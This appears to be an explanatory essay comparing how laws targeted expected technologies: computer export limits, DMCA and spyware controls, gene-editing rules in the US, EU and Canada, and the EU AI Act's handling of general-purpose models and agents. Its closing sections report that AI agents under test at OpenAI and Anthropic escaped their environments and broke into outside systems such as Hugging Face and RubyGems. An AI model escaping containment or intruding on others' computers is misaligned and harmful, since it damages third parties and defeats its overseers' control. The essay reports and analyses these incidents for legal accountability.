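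The Defense Department came to a similar view, which Commerce official William Reinsch described as "the futility of hardware controls" in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Under Secretary of Commerce* (2001). The new limit of 85,000 MTOPS equalled 32 Pentium III chips, and the department thought relatively unskilled people could reach it by networking ordinary machines. The administration wanted to protect specialised military software instead, much of which relied on classified data. But Congress had written MTOPS into a statute in 1997, so the administration could raise the limit but not stop using MTOPS. It asked Congress to repeal the requirement, and in 2003 the House voted against repeal, 217 to 207.

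The measure itself lasted until April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with "adjusted peak performance". The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had approved the new formula the previous December. It counts only high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of operations per second after weighting. A vector machine reached it at about 0.8 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

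This was a better proxy because it singled out expensive, specialised machines that few companies made, but it did not solve the problem of clusters. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world, and a stricter limit would not have denied China anything.

### Products that came in another form

In the same years, lawmakers also wrote rules around particular products they expected. The drafters of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act had in mind a "black box" for unlocking digital works. DeCSS, which appeared in the autumn of 1999, was instead a small program from a Norwegian teenager and two anonymous collaborators that unlocked films on DVD. The DVD cipher was easy to break partly because it used 40-bit keys, the length American export policy then favoured.

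The film studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted the program and linked to other copies. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech. It upheld the ban anyway, because Congress had restricted what the program does, not any idea it expresses.

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first law of its kind, was less successful. Its drafters expected people to sign contracts online with a private cryptographic key. A state-licensed company, called a certification authority, would check each person's identity and issue a certificate linking that person to the key. The Act set out these companies' duties and let them cap their liability, but someone who was careless with a private key could be liable for whatever a thief signed with it.

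The technology existed and could do what lawmakers expected, but, as with the digital tape recorder, they were wrong to think people would want it. People who bought things online typed in a card number or clicked a button, and they had little reason to pay for a certificate that exposed them to new losses. Few companies took out a licence. Certification authorities did become a real business, but mostly by certifying websites, so that a browser could check that it had reached the right bank. In 2000 Congress gave legal force to almost any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person uses with the intent to sign, and in 2006 Utah repealed its Act.

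The Wassenaar countries made the opposite mistake in December 2013, when they tried to control a product that was already on the market. Companies in Europe were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new control defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. It restricted the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

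That definition covered the spyware, but also much of the work of defending computers. Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to convince the software's maker that the flaw is real. If the maker was in another country, sending it the details could count as an export that needed a licence. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, but defenders have the consent of the computer's owner, which the definition didn't mention.

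The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 but withdrew it to reconsider after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted the sharing of technical information for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

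### The case for a number

The MTOPS limit looks easy to manage by comparison. President Clinton's last revision took effect nine days after he announced it. Supporters told Congress that the limit could move as technology advanced and provided a common way to classify any computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, some also argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. An exporter could calculate whether a sale needed a licence. A limit such as 195 MTOPS also avoided long litigation over meaning, like the twenty years courts spent on the word "offer" in the Telecommunications Act.

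These are real advantages, and the Commerce Department has since used performance limits again for AI chips. But being able to change a number quickly helps only if officials do change it, and for a good reason. They left the basic 40-bit limit in place for more than a year after Doligez had broken 40-bit encryption. They raised the MTOPS limit often, but usually to match what manufacturers were about to sell. They also lost track of some numbers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the computer rules in 2006, it found a 500 MTOPS figure in a section on licence applications that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit.

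How long the numbers worked is partly a matter of judgment. A Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark by the end of 1995, while GAO's evidence suggests the limit still kept some machines out of Tier 3 in 1998. The 40-bit limit lasted about three years before outsiders publicly broke 40-bit encryption. The computer limit probably lasted longer because supercomputers were large and came from only a few companies, so officials could sometimes trace them. When an American computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997, the United States got it back. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but agreed after two years of negotiation to move them to a commercial centre. Officials would have had no licence to enforce if the laboratory had used a cluster of ordinary personal computers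 instead.

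## How did rules written for early genetic engineering treat gene editing?

The American export limits of the 1990s went out of date because computers got faster. The problem with rules on genetically engineered crops was that biologists found new ways to alter a plant, and the rules covered some methods but not others that gave much the same result.

Lawmakers who worry about such crops can regulate the method or the result. A *process-based* rule covers an organism because of the method used to make it, such as inserting DNA from another species. A *product-based* rule covers it because of its traits, such as surviving a weedkiller, whether it came from a laboratory or from ordinary crossbreeding. Regulating the process makes sense if the method brings its own risks, or at least helps regulators find risky organisms. If the risk lies in the trait, it makes sense to regulate the product,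 because two plants with the same trait are then equally risky however they were made.

### The plant-pest trigger

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had no law on genetic engineering, but it had laws against plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or make them sick. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) used those laws to require permits for engineered plants.

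USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) sets out the trigger for regulation, which is in force again. The rule covers an engineered organism if a plant pest donated the DNA, received it, or served as the "vector" or "vector agent" that carried it into the cell. It also covers anything that APHIS has reason to believe is a plant pest. To free an organism from the rule, a developer must petition APHIS and show that it poses no plant pest risk.

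Whether a plant falls under this definition depends heavily on the tool its developer used:

- *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* is a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Biologists remove the tumour genes, add the gene they want, and let the bacterium deliver it. The finished plant is healthy, but a plant pest carried the DNA, so the rule covers it.
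- A gene gun shoots microscopic metal particles coated with DNA into plant cells. A speck of gold is not an organism, let alone a pest. If the DNA also comes from harmless species, no part of the definition applies.
- CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists developed in 2012, combines a protein that cuts DNA with a strand of RNA that guides it to a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few letters of DNA, which can switch off a gene. Developers often insert the genes for the CRISPR tool temporarily and then breed them out again. APHIS generally treated the resulting plants as outside the rule, even if *Agrobacterium* had delivered the temporary genes.

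When APHIS issued its rule in 1987, the rule covered most engineered plants, because it applied to plants made with plant-pest material and the usual technique relied on such material. APHIS presumed that a plant made this way was a risk until its developer proved otherwise, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). But the inventors of the gene gun published their alternative method that same year.

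The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro later engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, using a gene gun and DNA from plants that were not pests. In July 2011 USDA confirmed that the rule did not cover the grass, so Scotts could plant it without a permit. An earlier Scotts grass, a creeping bentgrass that tolerated the same weedkiller, contained DNA from plant pests, so it needed permits. In 2003 pollen from its trial fields in Oregon reached other grasses up to 21 kilometres away, and Scotts later paid a $500,000 penalty over the trials. A farmer or park manager who relied on glyphosate to control grass had much the same reason to worry about either product.

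USDA could also have used its power under the Plant Protection Act of 2000 to restrict "noxious weeds", which include plants that harm crops, natural resources or public health. But USDA lists noxious weeds by botanical group and treats an engineered plant just like its ordinary relatives. Campaigners asked USDA to list the engineered bluegrass, and it declined.

In April 2016 USDA gave the same answer about a white button mushroom from Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University. Mushrooms go brown partly because of an enzyme, and Yang had used CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from one of the six genes that produce it. The deletion reduced the enzyme's activity by about 30 percent and left no foreign DNA in the mushroom. It was the first CRISPR-edited organism USDA placed outside the rule.

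The trigger exempted both a mushroom that browns slowly and a herbicide-resistant grass that spreads by itself, because neither contained anything from a plant pest. Few people would want a long government review of the mushroom, but the case for reviewing the grass is stronger. The trigger also covered plants made with *Agrobacterium* that nobody expected to behave like pests. APHIS itself came to think that its definition covered both too much and too little. In 2017 it warned that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers had not used a plant pest to make them.

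### The SECURE rule

APHIS had been trying to replace the rule since 2004. In 2008 it proposed a replacement that would also consider noxious-weed risks, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another version in January 2017 and withdrew it in November. Meanwhile, developers wrote to ask whether the old rule covered their products, through a procedure known as "Am I Regulated". APHIS (2026) counts 168 such inquiries between fiscal years 2011 and 2020.

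APHIS issued the replacement, called the SECURE rule, in May 2020. It shifted the focus from the method to the trait. Many gene-edited plants were exempt because breeders could have produced the same change by conventional means. APHIS's *Confirmation Letters* (2025) lists the main exemptions: a change that results when the cell repairs a targeted cut without an added template, the replacement of a single DNA letter, and a gene or variant already known in the plant's gene pool. APHIS also exempted combinations of plant, trait and biological mechanism that it had already found harmless. Most other engineered plants needed at least an initial review, so a new plant like the Scotts bluegrass would no longer have avoided review just because it contained no pest DNA.

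Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 the district court struck the rule down. APHIS had spent more than a decade explaining why it should consider noxious-weed risks for engineered plants, and the court faulted it for deciding against this without addressing its own reasons. The court also faulted the agency for assuming that the kinds of changes breeders make are acceptably safe, although a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had called that assumption "not scientifically justified" for conventional crops.

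The groups had argued that genetic engineering was itself a sound trigger for regulation and that APHIS therefore had no scientific basis for any exemption. They lost on that point, and the judge did not hold that USDA must regulate by process. The Academy's warning fits a product-based rule at least as well as a process-based one. If conventional breeding can produce risky plants, the obvious response is to examine risky plants whether they were bred or engineered, but the 1987 trigger ignores conventional breeding.

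The court's decision brought back the earlier rule for new plants but did not affect the plants, at least 99 of them, that had already benefited. USDA again works under the older regulations (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In May 2026, USDA asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones. It reported that decades of reviews had not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microbes, and it suggested moving them into its general rules on plant pests. The Weed Science Society of America's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a reply posted on its website, opposes the move until USDA has an equally transparent and scientific framework under those general rules, citing international trade and public trust.

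USDA also planned a narrower proposal for July 2026 that would exempt products it had already deregulated, as well as plants and microbes that the Environmental Protection Agency regulates. The proposal had not appeared by August 3, according to *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). APHIS was still using the old procedures in November, when it announced a petition to deregulate an engineered corn, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

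### Two kinds of mutation in Europe

The European Union openly chose a process-based rule. Its Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Its annexes list which techniques do and do not count as genetic modification, much as the first draft of the EU AI Act would list programming techniques twenty years later. Anyone who wants to grow or sell a GMO must get an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and must label and trace the product.

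One of the exempt techniques was "mutagenesis", or causing mutations. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders had treated seeds with radiation or chemicals, which alter DNA at random, and kept the few plants that turned out better. This produced thousands of varieties, including barley for beer and red grapefruit. The word caused little difficulty in 2001. But CRISPR, which alters DNA at a place the developer chooses, also causes mutations, so lawyers could argue that the exemption covered it too.

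The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups brought the question to court, objecting to weedkiller-tolerant crops that breeders had made by mutagenesis without GMO review. In January 2018 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended reading the exemption broadly, but in July the judges ruled in case C-528/16 that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs and that the exemption covers only conventionally used methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full authorisation, while plants from irradiated seeds did not.

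Many biologists found this absurd, because radiation causes far more unintended changes than CRISPR does. But the judges relied on the directive's preamble, which justified the exemption by the older methods' long record, and the new methods had no such record. They also thought the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and could produce altered varieties much faster than radiation could. As in the American ruling on "the public switched network", judges interpreted a term according to the technology its drafters knew, but here that kept newer technology in the more heavily regulated category instead of out of it.

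The rule was also hard to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. If the two have identical DNA, no test can show which one was edited.

### The European reform

The EU adopted that regulation on June 17, 2026. It covers plants whose developers changed the DNA at chosen places or added genetic material available to conventional breeders. It divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have been produced by nature or conventional breeding, and the GMO rules stop applying to them once officials have verified this. Category 2 plants remain under the GMO rules, with some adjustments.

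The test for category 1 is largely numerical. A developer may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters at one place, or delete any number. Any one stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have at most three such changes. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes, so a plant with two copies may have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, may have 120. Longer insertions can also qualify if the sequence already exists in the breeders' gene pool and doesn't disrupt the plant's own genes, unless breeding could give the same result.

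These limits are proxies, like the key lengths in the export rules. They measure how much a developer has changed, which is a poor guide to what the change does. In some crops, replacing a single letter of DNA can make the plant survive a weedkiller. The EU therefore added a product test, which keeps a plant out of category 1 if its developer meant it to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide.

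The EU's reform only partly fits its description in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* as a shift towards judging plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made". According to the regulation itself, weedkiller-tolerant crops can cause trouble "regardless of the breeding technique", yet an edited one needs GMO authorisation and a conventionally bred one does not. The reform also covers only plants, and the EU still has no comparable route for edited farm animals and microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

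According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028, and edited plants stay under the old GMO rules until then. The new rules will start to apply almost ten years after the court's ruling.

### Canada's novel traits

Since the 1990s, Canada has decided which new plants to review based on their traits, regardless of how breeders made them. Regulators review a plant before release if it has a "novel trait", meaning roughly one that is new to that crop in Canada and could affect the environment. A separate rule covers novel foods. Canadian officials reviewed weedkiller-tolerant wheat made with chemical mutagenesis, although the plant-pest rule in the United States did not apply to it.

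The difference is easiest to see by taking one trait, a new tolerance to a weedkiller, and varying only the method.

| How the developer made the plant | United States, current plant-pest rule | European Union, GMO rules from July 2028 | Canada, novel-trait rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation or chemicals | Not covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Foreign gene, delivered by *Agrobacterium* | Covered | Covered | Covered |
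| Foreign gene, delivered by gene gun, no pest DNA | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small CRISPR edit, nothing left behind | Usually not covered | Covered, category 2 | Covered |

Canada's approach is the most consistent, but it is harder for breeders to apply. They know whether they used a gene gun, but may not know whether a trait is new enough, or different enough in degree, to count as novel. Canadian breeders have complained that this uncertainty discourages them from working on unusual traits. They can also face a safety review for a plant produced by ordinary crossbreeding, which almost no other country would require.

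In 2022 and 2023, Canadian regulators issued guidance that exempts many gene-edited plants from review if they contain no foreign DNA and lack certain traits. This made the rules more predictable for developers. Farm and environmental groups object that companies now largely decide whether their own plants are novel, and don't have to tell the public when they decide a plant isn't. Basing review on a plant's traits does not address the complaint about secrecy.

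### Designing around the text

*Perverse Innovation* (2015), by the law professor Dan Burk, discusses technology that people develop to satisfy a rule's wording while avoiding its purpose. In one of Burk's examples, as summarised in Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), breeders used chemicals and radiation to get around Europe's limits on genetically modified crops, even though these treatments may be more worrying than the methods the limits covered.

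Seed irradiation is an imperfect example, because breeders were using it decades before Europe limited genetic engineering. The law gave them a reason to keep using an old technique rather than invent a new one. The Scotts bluegrass is a better example, since its ingredients and delivery method fell outside every part of the American definition.

Burk does not think regulators should always close such gaps. Closing them may be futile, and some inventions made to avoid a rule turn out to be useful. Regulators might even leave a gap on purpose, provided that inventing something new costs a company less than following the rule literally, lobbying against it or breaking it. To discourage trivial evasions, Burk borrows patent law's doctrine of equivalents, under which swapping one part of an invention for a known substitute still counts as infringement. By that standard, the American rule would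 still have covered the bluegrass, because by 2011 the gene gun had been a well-known substitute for *Agrobacterium* for more than twenty years. CRISPR would have been a harder case because it was new and can leave a plant without any foreign DNA, which removes one of the things people worried about.

### Why regulate the method at all?

The comparison so far favours Canada, but there is a serious case for a process-based trigger. A rule based on traits works only if regulators know which traits to worry about, and when a method is new, neither they nor its inventors know what errors it tends to cause. The 2002 Academy study found no new category of risk in genetic engineering compared with conventional breeding. It still called engineering "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger", because nobody could scientifically rule out a risk in a particular plant without taking at least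 a first look. On this view, regulators should use the method to decide which plants to look at, then decide what to do next based on the plants' traits.

That argument weakens as experience accumulates. It was strong in 1987 and reasonable for CRISPR in 2018, six years after the method's invention, but it is much weaker for methods that APHIS has reviewed for decades. It also supports a rule that covers new methods generally, which the American trigger never did. The gene gun was newer than *Agrobacterium* and less familiar to regulators, yet developers could avoid regulation by using it.

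Traceability is a separate reason for process-based rules, and it applies even if the plants are safe. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice called LibertyLink turned up in the American rice supply. American officials considered it safe, but foreign buyers restricted imports, prices fell, and the rice's maker, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. The plaintiffs in the SECURE case had standing to sue because organic and other non-engineered farms would have to spend money to keep engineered genes out. A trait-based rule doesn't help these farmers if the trait is harmless. A process-based rule requires someone to keep records, which matter most when laboratory tests can't show whether a plant was engineered.

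Some people also object to the method itself, just as some shoppers care how a hen lived even if the eggs taste the same. The EU kept part of its process rule for them. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, a public database will list these plants, and sellers must label the seed, but not food made from the plants. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses Parliament of failing to protect consumers, farmers and breeders. A government could require a label on the food without requiring a full safety review, which would give shoppers a choice without treating every edited plant as a hazard.

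## What did the EU AI Act expect AI to be, and what arrived?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021. Like the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms, it listed the techniques it covered in an annex. Critics attacked the list, but the Commission made a more serious mistake in sorting AI systems by the use their makers intended, because some of the most capable systems were not built for any particular use.

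### A product with one job

The proposal defined an AI system as software that uses at least one listed technique and can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered machine learning, logic-based methods such as the expert systems of the 1980s, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. That last group includes a lot of ordinary software. In February 2023 ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, complained that the bill would regulate far more systems than necessary, because the new risks came from machine-learning systems whose workings people cannot interpret.

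A company's obligations depended on its system's "intended purpose", a term the final Act keeps. According to Pistillo's legal commentary, *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it means the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name.

The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It treated others as high-risk, including marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to check the training data, write technical documentation, make sure people could oversee the system, and certify that it met the rules. EU law treats lifts, toys and medical devices in much the same way.

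This suited the AI that regulators knew. A company that builds a program to sort job applications trains it on old applications with known outcomes. It can hold some of these back from training and count how often the program gets them right. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that when a program has a single task, evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and others can repeat the test.

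OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and it could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple computer code when a user asked in plain English. It met the proposal's definition of AI, which included machine learning. But the proposal's bans and high-risk rules didn't cover it, because OpenAI did not intend it for any of the uses they listed.

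Under the April 2021 draft, a small company that built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of GPT-3 would have been the provider of a high-risk system. The draft required such a system's training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but the company had never seen GPT-3's training data and could not change it. OpenAI could, but the draft would have placed no obligations on it. The draft therefore failed to account for models that could do many jobs, even though its definition of AI was broad enough to include them.

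The proposal's first ban also came close to regulating an imagined capability. It covered systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to change someone's behaviour in a harmful way, and it is hard to name a product that did this in 2021. The final Act keeps the phrase but adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which a chatbot can use without subliminal messages.

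### General-purpose models enter the bill

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the gap first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft with an article on "general purpose AI systems". Under the article, these systems would fall outside the Act until somebody gave them a regulated purpose, and that person would become the provider. This settled the legal question, but the small company in the example would still have the same problem.

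France took over the chair in 2022 and took the opposite approach. The Council's final position, from December 2022, would have applied high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. The Commission was to decide later how to adapt those duties. A provider could avoid them by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. ChatGPT had come out only six days before the Council adopted this position, so the governments were not reacting to it.

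The European Parliament, still working on its version, responded in June 2023 by proposing separate duties for "foundation models", which it described as "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data and register the model, whatever customers later did with it. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act became law in 2024.

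The Act's final definition of an AI system no longer lists techniques. The Council had already dropped statistical methods, and the test is now whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This wording is close to a definition already adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The final text also replaces "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". That fits a language model better, since it can learn to translate Danish while learning to predict words, without anyone setting translation as an objective. Any system that uses a large language model almost certainly meets the new definition, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), though makers of traditional data-analysis software still can't tell whether their products do.

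The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A model is the trained network, and a system is a model plus the software that lets people or other programs use it.

### What applies now

The final Act bans some uses of AI, including emotion recognition at work and in schools. It imposes the product-safety duties described above on high-risk uses. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

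These duties start at different times, and an amending law, the digital omnibus, has moved some of the dates. The omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had proposed it partly because the technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 |
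| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2026) |
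| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2027) |

The omnibus added the ninth ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with "nudification" apps. One such app had attracted worldwide attention in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal, so the Commission had missed this capability too. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

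Defenders of the Act can reasonably say that the proposal regulated the wrong kind of AI, but that the Council and the Parliament changed it before it became law. The use-based rules also still cover a general-purpose model when someone puts it to a listed use. For example, a company that sells a chatbot for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, whatever model the chatbot runs on. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses, as these rules do. They call rules aimed at all general-purpose models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such models have no purpose in common, so the rules can be based on little except size and computing power, which are poor proxies for harm.

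The correction was partly due to luck. The bill took a little over three years to become law, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through. If the Commission had started two years earlier, Parliament might well have finished the bill before most of its members had tried a chatbot.

The other half of the defence won't hold in practice until December 2027. An employer using a general-purpose model to rank applicants today must still follow data-protection and discrimination law, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone involved. These duties, written for the AI that the Commission expected in 2021, will be the last part of the Act to take effect. The Commission is now enforcing the part that lawmakers added in 2023.

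### Agents and their many makers

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use, such as a web browser, a company's files or another firm's software. The Act as adopted in 2024 does not mention agents, but its general terms cover them. Under the Act, an AI system may have "varying levels of autonomy", and its outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments". Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an agent, for instance if it phones them.

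The rules on general-purpose models come closer. The Act requires the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The preamble lists tool use among the sources of such risk, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. But the resulting duties attach to the model, which does not become an agent until somebody connects it to tools. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window may be much riskier with a browser and an administrator's password.

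For high-risk uses, agents bring back the question of purpose in a new form. Suppose a small firm buys a general office agent and tells it to deal with the applications for a bookkeeping job. The agent reads the applications, looks up the candidates online, sends some files to another company's scoring tool and writes the rejections. Ranking applicants is a listed use, so somebody in this story should have the duties that come with it. There are several candidates:

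- The company that sells the agent is its provider, but it intended the agent for office work in general, and its instructions may rule out hiring.
- The small firm is a *deployer*, which the Act defines as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", apart from personal use. Deployers have fairly light duties. But anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk turns into a provider, with the full set. The firm may have done that by typing one sentence.
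- The maker of the scoring tool is the provider of its own system, which is high-risk if it is meant for recruitment. The firm would then arguably be a deployer of that tool as well, though nobody at the firm knows that it exists.
- The developer of the underlying model owes only the general-purpose duties, unless it also sells the agent.

Wang and colleagues find the same difficulty with general-purpose AI in general, because so many companies contribute to the final product that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The Act partly accounts for this by requiring suppliers to give information to the companies that build on their work. But the requirement assumes that somebody arranged the supply chain in advance, and an agent can put together a new one in the middle of a task.

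Human oversight is hard to apply to agents for a similar reason. The Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system's output and stop the system. An employer can check a ranked list of job applicants before acting on it, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes may have sent the rejections before anyone reviews the result. A provider can make the agent ask for permission at certain steps, and the Act's general wording would support requiring this, but it does not specify which steps or how many.

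### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the open internet and broke into other organisations' computers. The Act is the only EU law written with such models in mind, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests.

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models if science is the "sole purpose" for which somebody "specifically developed" them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

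On one reading, these provisions put the tests beyond the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a product reaches the market (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Similarly, a toymaker's duties under safety law cover the toys it sells, not the prototypes in its workshop. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report (cited in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

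The Commission reads the Act more widely. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. Pistillo offers a route by which even a model that nobody outside the company can buy might count:

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to customers, but also when it supplies it "for own use in the Union". Giving staff in a European office access to an in-house tool could be enough.
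2. To get much work out of a model, the company has to connect it to tools and data, which makes it part of a system.
3. According to the Act's preamble, a model that its developer has built into a system and put into service "should be considered to be placed on the market".

However, the same paragraph of the preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial model is probably essential to a product, but a court would have to decide.

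Pistillo also reads the scientific exemption narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest a model built only for science, and the preamble distinguishes science from "product-oriented research". To help distinguish them, Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be a small model that researchers train to deceive people to study how deception arises. This is only a rough guide, because science can also be done on a huge scale, as at CERN's particle collider. But a company testing a model it hopes to sell, or to use in building one to sell, would struggle to claim that science was its only purpose. It would also struggle to describe the conditions as controlled after the model had got out.

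The exemption for testing before release is a stronger defence. Pistillo accepts that research and testing fall outside the Act until a company puts the system to use for customers or its own staff. On that view, the exemption appears to apply if only testers had ever run a model. It would not apply if the model was already on sale or employees in Europe were already working with it, because the tests would not have come "prior to" its sale or use.

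Article 2(8) complicates this by adding that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Agents that break into a real company's servers are certainly in real-world conditions, but the break-in may not count as testing. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The drafters were thinking of something like a trial of a new screening tool in a working hospital, and an accident is not obviously a trial of anything. As with "offer" in the American Telecommunications Act, the law's reach now depends on a few ordinary words that the drafters chose for a different situation.

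Under the narrower reading, a developer would, oddly, have duties for a model it sells but few or none for a more powerful one it keeps for itself. Companies were already keeping more powerful models in-house while the bill was pending. As Pistillo points out, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and said so publicly at the time. Lawmakers could also have addressed such models explicitly, as California did in 2025 when it required large developers to manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their models.

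### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models starting August 2, 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It asked how the companies secure their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release.

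The inquiry narrowed in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on loss of control that month.

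Soares reports that officials had by then acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report, required under the Act, on an earlier incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Act could have required that report only if it applies to at least some tests.

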